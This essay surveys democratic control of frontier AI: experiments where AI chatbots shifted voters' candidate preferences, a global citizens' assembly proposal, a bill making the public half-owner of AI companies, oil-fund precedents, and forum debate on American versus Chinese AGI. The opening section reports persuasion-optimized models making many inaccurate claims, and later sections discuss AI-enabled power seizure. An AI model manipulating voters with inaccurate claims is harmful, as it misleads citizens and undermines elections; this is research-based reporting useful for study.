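*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in December 2025, reports experiments before real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About 6,000 people rated the candidates, talked with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and then rated them again. In the American experiment, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while a model that supported Trump moved likely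 Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift was roughly four times the effect that earlier research had found for television-style political ads. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

The models persuaded people mainly by politely offering facts and evidence, and a version that was not allowed to use facts was much less persuasive. Some of the models' claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries they made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right.

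*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined what makes a model persuasive, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. People typically talked with a model for about nine minutes. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model made much less difference. When the researchers asked some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion remained.

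The most effective way to persuade people was to fill the conversation with information. Models optimized for persuasion in every respect moved people by about 16 points on average, and moved those initially opposed by 26 points. But about 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the study. This doesn't show that lies persuade better than truth. A model that makes many claims quickly seems to run short of good ones, and people can't check twenty claims during a nine-minute conversation.

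These effects are large for political persuasion, but they are not changes in votes. The researchers paid participants for their time and attention, and most measured opinions immediately afterwards. A four-point shift on a scale of support rarely changes which candidate someone prefers. In a real campaign, the other side would respond, perhaps with its own AI, and many voters would end the conversation.

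*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for the difficulty of reaching people. It estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary methods, but that ordinary methods were much easier to scale. The difficulty of scaling is reassuring about a campaign that has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but less so about a company whose chatbot people already consult every day, or a government that could tell such a company what the chatbot should say.

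The midterm results do not show how much AI persuasion matters. The party that made most of the AI ads lost, but it might have lost by more without them, and video ads are a different form of persuasion from conversations with an AI.

### A hundredfold increase between elections

Even well-informed voters can act only at elections. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks.

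Americans elect a new House every two years. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100-fold between elections. Public models could already complete tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tests, so by the November 2028 election the figure would be around 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work. Voters who chose a Congress based on what AI could do in 2026 would not be able to replace it until AI's abilities were very different.

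The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. METR's original estimate, in early 2025, was seven months, which would mean an elevenfold increase over two years. A time horizon also measures only one kind of ability. An AI that can finish software projects a hundred times as long is not necessarily a hundred times as dangerous, and half of its attempts at them still fail.

Courts, agencies and legislatures keep working between elections, and some of them are quick. Judge Lin blocked most of the penalties against Anthropic 27 days after Trump announced the ban, about a quarter of the time one doubling takes. Legislators can also avoid passing a new law for every new model by writing rules that take effect automatically, such as one requiring an outside audit of any model that passes a certain test. Politicians who expect to face voters may change course early, as the AI super PACs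 did.

This reply works for most AI policy, but the fastest institutions are often the least answerable. The Commerce Department could take Anthropic's best models off the market at once, but the administration kept the details of its testing framework secret. A legislature is slower partly because it debates in public. In a February interview that Lovely quotes, Amodei gave this slowness as a reason not to let representative governments help write Claude's principles, at least for now. He has also said that joint oversight by democratic governments would be "the work of years", but has written that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2027.

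Waiting for the next election does the most damage when a mistake is permanent. Voters can wait two years to get a bad tax exemption for data centres repealed, but if a government used those two years to build an army of AI systems loyal to the president, the next election might come too late to undo it.

### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, have proposed a way to give ordinary people a say without waiting for an election. A global citizens' assembly would set the pace of the most advanced AI development, independently of AI companies and national governments. Members of such assemblies are usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations.

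Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, starts from an apparent agreement that AI progress should slow down. On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown. But each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. The race between companies is connected to the race between countries, since "if we slow down, China wins" is the companies' main argument against binding rules at home.

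Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting even if everyone else cooperates.

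An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing ahead is worth 4, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. The company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all its rivals will. With one rival that is 80% likely to cooperate, it should slow down. With five such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all cooperate is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it should race.

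On this view, the companies need assurance more than force. Someone has to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and all sides have to believe the report. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who use the companies' own definitions of danger, will not reassure a rival government. An assembly representing the world's population might be more credible to both Washington and Beijing.

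The proposal addresses several weaknesses of elections. Foreigners would have a voice, which no American election gives them. Members would have time to question experts and check claims, unlike a voter who sees an undisclosed fake on a phone. But lobbyists would have fewer people to persuade in a small assembly, and members who asked a chatbot for help would be relying on one of the companies they were judging. Deliberation can also be slow. France's citizens' convention on climate, which began in 2019, took about nine months, long enough for two and a half of METR's doublings.

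Enforcement is the hardest part. National assemblies have worked best when a government had agreed in advance to act on the result. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, parliament called a referendum, and voters changed the constitution in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. Enforcement would be harder still for a global assembly, because it would have no parliament to turn its decisions into law and would need permission to enter a data centre in Texas or Guizhou.

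If the AI race is a stag hunt, this need not be fatal, because companies and governments would want to cooperate once they trusted one another. But a government might think the first superintelligence would let it defeat every rival. It would then prefer racing to a shared slowdown even if everyone else kept their promises, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The assembly could announce that the government had broken the agreement, but other governments would have to respond, perhaps by cutting off its supply of advanced chips. At the next election, American voters could at least punish a president who ignored the assembly, but Chinese citizens could not do the same to their leaders.

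## The proposal for a public fund to own half of US AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the American public half-owner of every large AI company in the country. Americans would receive some of the profits, and a government commission would vote on their behalf. The bill is the most ambitious attempt so far to ensure by law that AI benefits everyone. It would also give public officials a say inside the companies, which neither elections nor local votes on data centres can do.

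### How the fund would work

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. These companies include Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the government would take half of only that business. Axios doubts that anyone could separate the AI business from the rest. For example, a search engine that answers questions with a language model would belong to both.

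Companies would pay the 50% tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and hand them to the Treasury. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The government would receive half of every class of share, including any with extra votes that the founders had kept. If the company later gave an employee a share, it would have to give the fund one too.

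Seven commissioners would manage the fund, each serving a five-year term. The president would nominate them from lists written by congressional leaders, four by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides a chair and vice chair, the commission would have members with backgrounds in labour, fund management, AI, privacy and national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, describes the names as bipartisan, but the minority party would write none of the lists. Its senior committee members would have a right to be consulted about five of the seats.

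With exactly half the votes, the fund could block many decisions but could make none alone. A merger or the sale of the company usually needs a majority of the shareholders' votes, so the fund could stop either. But directors and managers, not shareholders, decide whether to release a model or replace 10,000 workers, so the fund's influence over those decisions would depend largely on the directors the commission chose. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders expected the government to have as many seats on each board as everyone else combined. A tied board could neither approve a merger nor order managers to halt a release, so the public's directors would need at least one other director's vote to stop managers from launching a dangerous model.

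The bill would make that somewhat easier. The public's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. Shareholders could not sue any director for supporting those goals.

### What Americans would be paid

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at the valuations of June 2026. Each year Congress could pay out 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans, so the office's figure of "more than $1,000" is right if the fund actually has that money.

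The money might not exist for some time. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, so Sanders expects the cash to come from the dividends that companies pay shareholders. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in 2024. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies pay no dividends because they make no profit. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion on its operations in 2025, twice its revenue, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

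Citizens would also not be entitled to the $1,000. Under the bill, the 5% is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to vote for the payment every year. It could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending cheques, and those might be better uses.

### Humanity's knowledge and Americans' money

Sanders justifies the tax on the grounds that AI's abilities come from material the public created. Companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying the creators. He therefore calls AI a public resource in the bill and concludes that the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity".

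The fund would pay only people in the United States. A Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model would get nothing, while an American who had never written anything would get the full amount. If Congress applied the bill's reasoning literally and divided $350 billion among the world's population of just over 8 billion, each person would receive about $43. That is about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day, so a global payment would do more good per dollar than the American one, but supporting it would win members of Congress few votes.

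Some foreigners would even lose money. Norway's public investment fund owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and most other large listed technology companies, and the bill would halve its stake in their AI businesses without compensation. American pension funds would suffer the same loss, but their members would at least receive the dividend.

Other governments can tax the AI companies' sales in their own countries, but poor countries have few such sales to tax, and no other government can take half of a company in California. Congress answers to Americans, and the bill gives the benefits of a worldwide resource to the people whose votes Congress needs, much as selectorate theory predicts. The bill is slightly more generous than that, because it promises a decent standard of living to "every man, woman and child in the United States", which would include immigrants who cannot vote.

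### Whether the tax would be legal

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes the bill. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) quote their colleague Ilya Somin, a law professor, who calls the plan "a pretty obvious case of confiscation". The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and Somin thinks this applies even though Sanders calls the transfer a tax.

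A respectable reply is that the Supreme Court wrote in 2013 that taxes are not takings, and the federal estate tax already takes up to 40% of a very large inheritance. But estate tax is owed in money, and the heirs decide what to sell. In 2015 the Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it, and making companies hand over shares is closer to that than an ordinary tax is. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in a few states. This is presumably why Sanders describes his tax as an excise on AI activity.

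A voluntary deal would avoid most of these problems, but Huddleston and DeHaven doubt it would be truly voluntary, because the companies depend on the government for contracts, permits and lenient treatment under competition law.

### Who would control the commissioners

Under the bill, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its history, which a new AI fund would not share.

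A president could probably dismiss a commissioner for voting the fund's shares in a way the president opposed. The Court's majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that used half a company's votes to pursue goals set by Congress would come close to that description. Sanders could still argue that voting shares is different from the rule-making and prosecution that worried the Court.

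The president could not appoint a friend instead, because any replacement would have to come from a congressional list and win confirmation. Congress could also require a supermajority for the commission's decisions, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions for agencies in general. If five of the seven had to agree, the president's party could not act alone. But the same rule would make it harder for the commission to block anything.

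The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank critical of the proposal, points out that the Trump administration recently used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. R Street regards this as political meddling. The plant's workers may have thought it was what public ownership is for, and Sanders's commissioners would have a duty to promote worker welfare. Whether such a decision is an abuse depends partly on whether one thinks it should be based on profit.

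The worry is more serious for AI because so many people get information from it. A government with influence over a chatbot's maker could affect what the chatbot tells voters about the government. R Street notes that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has already threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* objects to the government being regulator, customer and shareholder at once, and warns of an AI "aligned with political power". The Anthropic dispute suggests how this could go wrong. The Pentagon had to threaten the company in public because its directors were free to refuse, and the courts could help only because Anthropic sued. If commissioners whom Trump could dismiss had chosen half of those directors, the board might have given up the limits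 on surveillance and autonomous weapons without a public argument, or failed to agree to sue. Under another president, the same directors might have insisted on stricter limits. The bill would make companies' restraint depend more on who won the last presidential election.

American Action Forum also worries that one owner with half the votes in every AI company could stop those companies from competing. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating rivals, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the public's directors have the same goals.

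Prohibiting coordination between competitors may be a mistake from the point of view of safety. Each company says it would slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same, and an owner with seats on every board could help provide that assurance. But the commission might break the law by arranging a joint slowdown, because that is a form of coordination.

### Profiting from companies that the government must restrain

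A stake would give the government a financial reason to want AI companies to grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Huddleston and DeHaven expect regulators to hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the price of the government's shares.

Sanders's fund would extend this incentive to every household. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. A politician who opposed the rule could tell voters exactly what it would cost them. The public is now hostile to the industry, but might become less so after many years of receiving cheques from it.

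Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would put the same pressure on his own fund. The text that he and Representative Greg Casar published in September would also require developers to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Much of the companies' value rests on investors' hopes for such systems, so the ban would make the public's shares worth less. Sanders evidently accepts that loss, but a later Congress that had come to rely on $350 billion a year for health care might not.

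Governments already have a milder version of this conflict of interest, because they tax the profits of the companies they regulate. But corporate taxes come from the whole economy, so governments don't depend too heavily on any one industry. A fund that held shares in companies across the economy would likewise have a weaker motive to protect AI companies in particular.

Ethical rules may not be enough to constrain a public fund. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the rules under which the country's investment fund sells its shares in companies on ethical grounds. The government feared that the rules would force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, even though it owns only a percent or two of each.

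### Smaller stakes and public models

Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman privately suggested a government stake to the administration well before Sanders published his plan. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was proposing that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a national fund (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the fund could pay each American about $100 a year.

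Trump likes the general idea. In June he said a public partnership with the companies "would be a beautiful thing", although David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned the same morning against a fusion of companies and government. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but said of taking stakes in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. In an essay quoted by Roll Call, Dario Amodei proposes other methods, including a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies.

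A 5% stake would give the public some money but almost no power to block a decision. Sanders told reporters that people need "the ability to stand up and say no". But willing companies would not challenge the smaller stake in court, and the government would have less to lose by regulating them strictly.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders prefer that governments build their own AI models, as they argue in their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). Switzerland's public universities built one in 2025, called Apertus, whose weights and training data are open to inspection. A public model would give people an alternative to the companies without taking anyone's shares, and the government would not depend on the companies doing well. But it would not stop a private developer from building something dangerous. Apertus was also far less capable than the best commercial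 models when it was released. A government that spent enough to catch up with them would face the problem in Dickens's scenario of how to hold the head of a powerful public project accountable.

Sanders's bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and records no action since the day Sanders introduced the bill, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, but Trump could still veto it.

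### What Norway and Alaska did with oil money

Sanders names Norway's and Alaska's oil funds as models. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports Tad DeHaven's objection that those governments already owned or controlled the oil, whereas AI companies belong to their shareholders. Even if DeHaven is right, the two funds are the best evidence of what happens to shared wealth after a democracy collects it.

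Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns part of many fields directly. Parliament created its oil fund in 1990, six years before the fund had any money. The fund is now worth more than $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for every Norwegian, but it helps to pay for public services rather than paying people directly. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government may spend, over time, only what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. It first estimated this at 4% of the fund a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. It can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom.

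The Norwegian fund also avoids several dangers critics see in Sanders's plan. It invests only abroad, so ministers can't use it to direct companies at home, and it may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. Sanders would put everything into one domestic industry and take half the votes. If his fund followed Norway's 3% rule, it would pay about $610 a person instead of $1,020.

Alaska's fund is closer to what Sanders proposes, because it pays residents directly. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties. Governor Jay Hammond also wanted a dividend, so that residents would have a reason to defend the fund against politicians. The state first planned to pay more to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against newcomers. In 1982 every eligible resident, including children,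 received $1,000.

Hammond's idea worked for a long time. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings for public services, and 83% said no. But after the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker faced a deficit of billions of dollars, and in 2016 he vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued because a state law set a formula for the dividend. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously upheld the cut. It ruled that the constitution protected the savings, but that the dividend had to compete with schools and roads for money in each year's budget. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to restore the full amount. The legislature mostly refused to pay it. Sanders's bill lists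 the dividends since then as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 dividend was the same amount as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

This is moderately good evidence for the claim that democratic control of AI would benefit everyone. Alaskans have received a payment every year for more than four decades, and a governor who cut it suffered politically. But voters could not protect its size once the government needed the money for something else. Sanders's dividend would have the same weakness, because it too would depend on an annual vote.

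### Whether oil weakens democracy

Most oil-rich countries have had a worse experience. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Ross suggested that a government with oil can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends them, and that it can also buy support with generous benefits and pay for a large security force.

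Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, because comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark, which differ in many ways besides oil, can mislead. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and that some became more democratic.

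Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until governments nationalised their oil industries, mainly in the 1970s, so earlier rulers had little oil money to spend. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data with this in mind, they found that since about 1980 oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democratic.

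*The Political Resource Curse* (2014), by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark, helps to reconcile these findings. It examines the survival of dictatorships and democracies separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Resource income helped dictatorships last but had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. This is reassuring for the United States, which would begin as a democracy. But the finding is an average and doesn't rule out cases like Venezuela. Venezuela had held competitive elections since 1958, but its democracy decayed under Hugo Chávez and then Nicolás Maduro while oil funded much of the government's spending.

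### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the same reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government that could collect its revenue from a few AI companies would lose much of its reason to educate everyone else and keep them healthy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from taxpayers to the soldiers and officials whom rulers also need. Each ministry or company could have sensible reasons to replace people with AI, but together, these decisions could leave the public with little influence over any of these institutions, even if nobody planned a coup.

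At its initial size, Sanders's fund would not make the government independent of taxpayers. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than $4 trillion a year, over four-fifths of federal revenue. The fund would need at least $80 trillion, more than eleven times Sanders's estimate, to replace them with a 5% annual payout. But if AI replaced most workers, those taxes would shrink and the companies would probably be worth far more. Public ownership would then be one of the few ways for people without jobs to receive an income, and that income would be controlled by a government that no longer needed their work.

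Norway is the best counterexample to this fear. All its adults could vote by 1913, more than fifty years before it found oil, and it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. When the oil money arrived, Norway already had honest courts, strong parties and a capable civil service, and politicians who wanted to keep their jobs used the money for the public.

But Norway's government has continued to need its citizens despite its oil wealth. The fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxes on people and businesses outside the oil industry. The government also needs citizens to staff hospitals and serve in the army. Qatar may be a closer parallel to an economy run by AI. Nearly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. Its rulers share gas wealth generously with the small number of citizens,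 who have little power to remove them, and give the foreign workers much less. This suggests that a government can keep paying people whose labour it hardly needs, but that those people depend on its goodwill.

The most useful part of Norway's example may be its timing. Parliament set up the fund before there was any money to divide, when every government still depended on ordinary taxpayers. American voters are in a similar position in 2026, and would have much less leverage if they waited until AI companies could fund the government without their taxes.

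## Whether foreigners should prefer an American AI to a Chinese one

American voters can still demand a share of what AI companies earn because American politicians need their votes, but those politicians don't need the votes of Brazilians or Kenyans. In April 2025, Tomás B. (2025) posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. Writing as a citizen of neither country, Tomás B. asked why such a person should expect an AGI that serves the US government (USG) to treat them better than one that serves the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

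The question assumes that an AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power controlled it. Tomás B. doubted this but accepted it for the sake of argument, because influential people in AI based their reasoning on it and seemed to take American superiority for granted.

### The case for an American lead

One of those people was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Kannegieter (2024) summarises its main forecast as AGI arriving as soon as 2027. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could defeat every other country. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition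 lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade and thinks the leading country could disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner trusts societies that can experiment and correct their errors. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so his case doesn't depend on Americans having better ones. A dictator with superintelligence could make errors permanent. Robot police would never mutiny, and AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty, so the coups and revolts that ended earlier dictatorships would no longer happen. A comfortable lead would also let democracies delay development for, say, six months if they needed the time to make a system safe. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence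 with China and stay out of its affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and proliferation.

For a foreigner, that deal is the most important part of the argument, but Aschenbrenner says little about it. He would offer it partly because a desperate rival might try to sabotage the American project. A country too weak to do that would have much less bargaining power. He also admits that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush dissent, and he can only hope that the American tradition of tolerating disagreement will hold. He observes that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*), but for much of that time they did not protect slaves or Native Americans.

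Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pays more attention to what democracies might do wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he ranked the four kinds of actor most likely to use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the CCP first because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. He put democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies, including his own, last. Like Forethought, he fears that AI would let rulers do without people who might refuse cruel orders. He would therefore refuse to sell China advanced chips and would give democracies AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

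Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He would ban governments, without exception, from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. Because this ban covers only domestic use, it doesn't protect foreigners, and neither did Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. But he also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, and suggests treating some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity. That would protect foreigners if anyone could enforce it against the country with the strongest AI.

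By the autumn, Amodei had softened his position on the speed of AI progress, but not on China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress but warned that not building AI at all could leave it to authoritarian powers. That month he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. In late November, after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, Amodei called government by AI a "terrible idea". He said that nobody should sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that AI's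 risks depend heavily on who builds it and "the societies that govern it". The essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, connects with the Democrats' coming control of Congress.

If self-determination matters that much, foreigners have a claim to it too. Lovely's complaint that nobody voted for AGI applies even more to Kenyans, who will not get a vote on it even if Americans someday do.

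Other critics doubt that the danger from China is as clear as Amodei suggests. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model is not enough for military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI so powerful that none of these mattered.

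### Checks, stakeholders and inertia

In one of the most popular answers to Tomás B.'s question, Erich Grunewald argues that American voters, judges, journalists and nonprofits have some influence over the government, and could encourage it to act responsibly or help to stop someone who used an early AGI to concentrate power. He also considers the United States more open. He expects that the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, and cites the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19.

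Openness, unlike elections, can help foreigners without anyone intending it to. A news report about a dangerous experiment in California informs readers in Nairobi as well as voters in Los Angeles. But another commenter, ProgramCrafter, replied that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are, and the Trump administration has since kept the details of its own AI testing secret. The United States and China differ more in what journalists and employees can reveal without going to prison than in what the laboratories publish.

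The other checks do less for foreigners, because they work mainly for people who can vote or sue. For example, Judge Lin protected Anthropic, an American company, from the Pentagon, but Iranians could not have asked her to stop the war.

The commenter Mis-Understandings wrote that most people who argue for preferring American AI are American or could become so. They see elections as a living institution in which they have a stake, so they expect an AI controlled through elections to give people like them some say. Mis-Understandings added that such an institution "might generalize to everybody is a stakeholder". American allies used to have a weaker form of this hope, because the United States generally treated members of its bloc well even when it was much stronger than they were. Mis-Understandings thought this had been obvious a year earlier but no longer was.

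Thane Ruthenis thought the argument had once been reasonable because earlier administrations were slow bureaucracies. If one had suddenly acquired overwhelming power, it might have carried on behaving much as before, out of inertia more than kindness. Thane Ruthenis saw the Trump administration as far more wilful, already testing the limits on its power, and expected it to exploit a superintelligence eagerly.

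Events in 2026 partly support this. Departments obeyed Trump's ban on Claude almost at once, though the administration also obeyed Judge Lin's injunction. Even a better president who replaced officials with AI would lose the benefit of their inertia.

A user called Afterimage, who was not American either, said the best argument for the United States was that someone more ethical would replace Trump in under four years. That is an advantage over China, where Xi Jinping has no term limit. But it would help foreigners only if the superintelligence arrived after Trump left office and the next president cared more about them than he did.

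### Values that claim to be universal

Another reply to Tomás B.'s question, from a user called Ben, explains why American ideals might not reassure people who are not American, even though those ideals are supposed to apply to everyone. Ben imagines a Chinese AI that considers Confucian thought excellent for China and doesn't mind if other countries have worse philosophies, as long as they do China no harm. An American AI might believe that democracy is right for everyone, and would then see the Taliban as a problem to solve even if Afghanistan never dealt with America again. Ben much prefers America's stated ideals, but thinks universal values make it more likely that one power would dominate the world.

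An Afghan girl whose government will not let her attend secondary school might welcome some foreign interference. Imposing democracy is also unusual because an AI that followed democratic principles would have to ask Afghans what they wanted. But the people directing the AI might decide for Afghans instead, as American officials did for Iraqis in 2003.

China's record of war appears better than America's, but it may be weak evidence of what China would do with a dominant system. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam, whereas the United States has since fought in Iraq, Afghanistan and Iran, among other places. For most of that time, though, China was too weak to fight far from home. It also defines its own affairs broadly. Its government claims Taiwan, which it has never ruled, and it crushed the protest movement in Hong Kong after promising the city a high degree of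 autonomy.

Foreigners are too varied a group for one answer. Someone in Taipei has an obvious reason to fear a Chinese AI, and someone in Tehran an American one. For someone in Nairobi, it may matter more which country would share what its AI produced.

### Whether China would share more

A user called sammyboiz thought China would share the gains from AGI more fairly than the United States. In the United States, productivity has risen for fifty years while the very rich have taken much of the gain, and sammyboiz expected an American AGI to continue the trend and leave everyone else with a basic income at best. The CCP keeps its capitalists under control and officially believes in common ownership. sammyboiz considered a fair distribution of resources at least a hundred times as important as American free speech.

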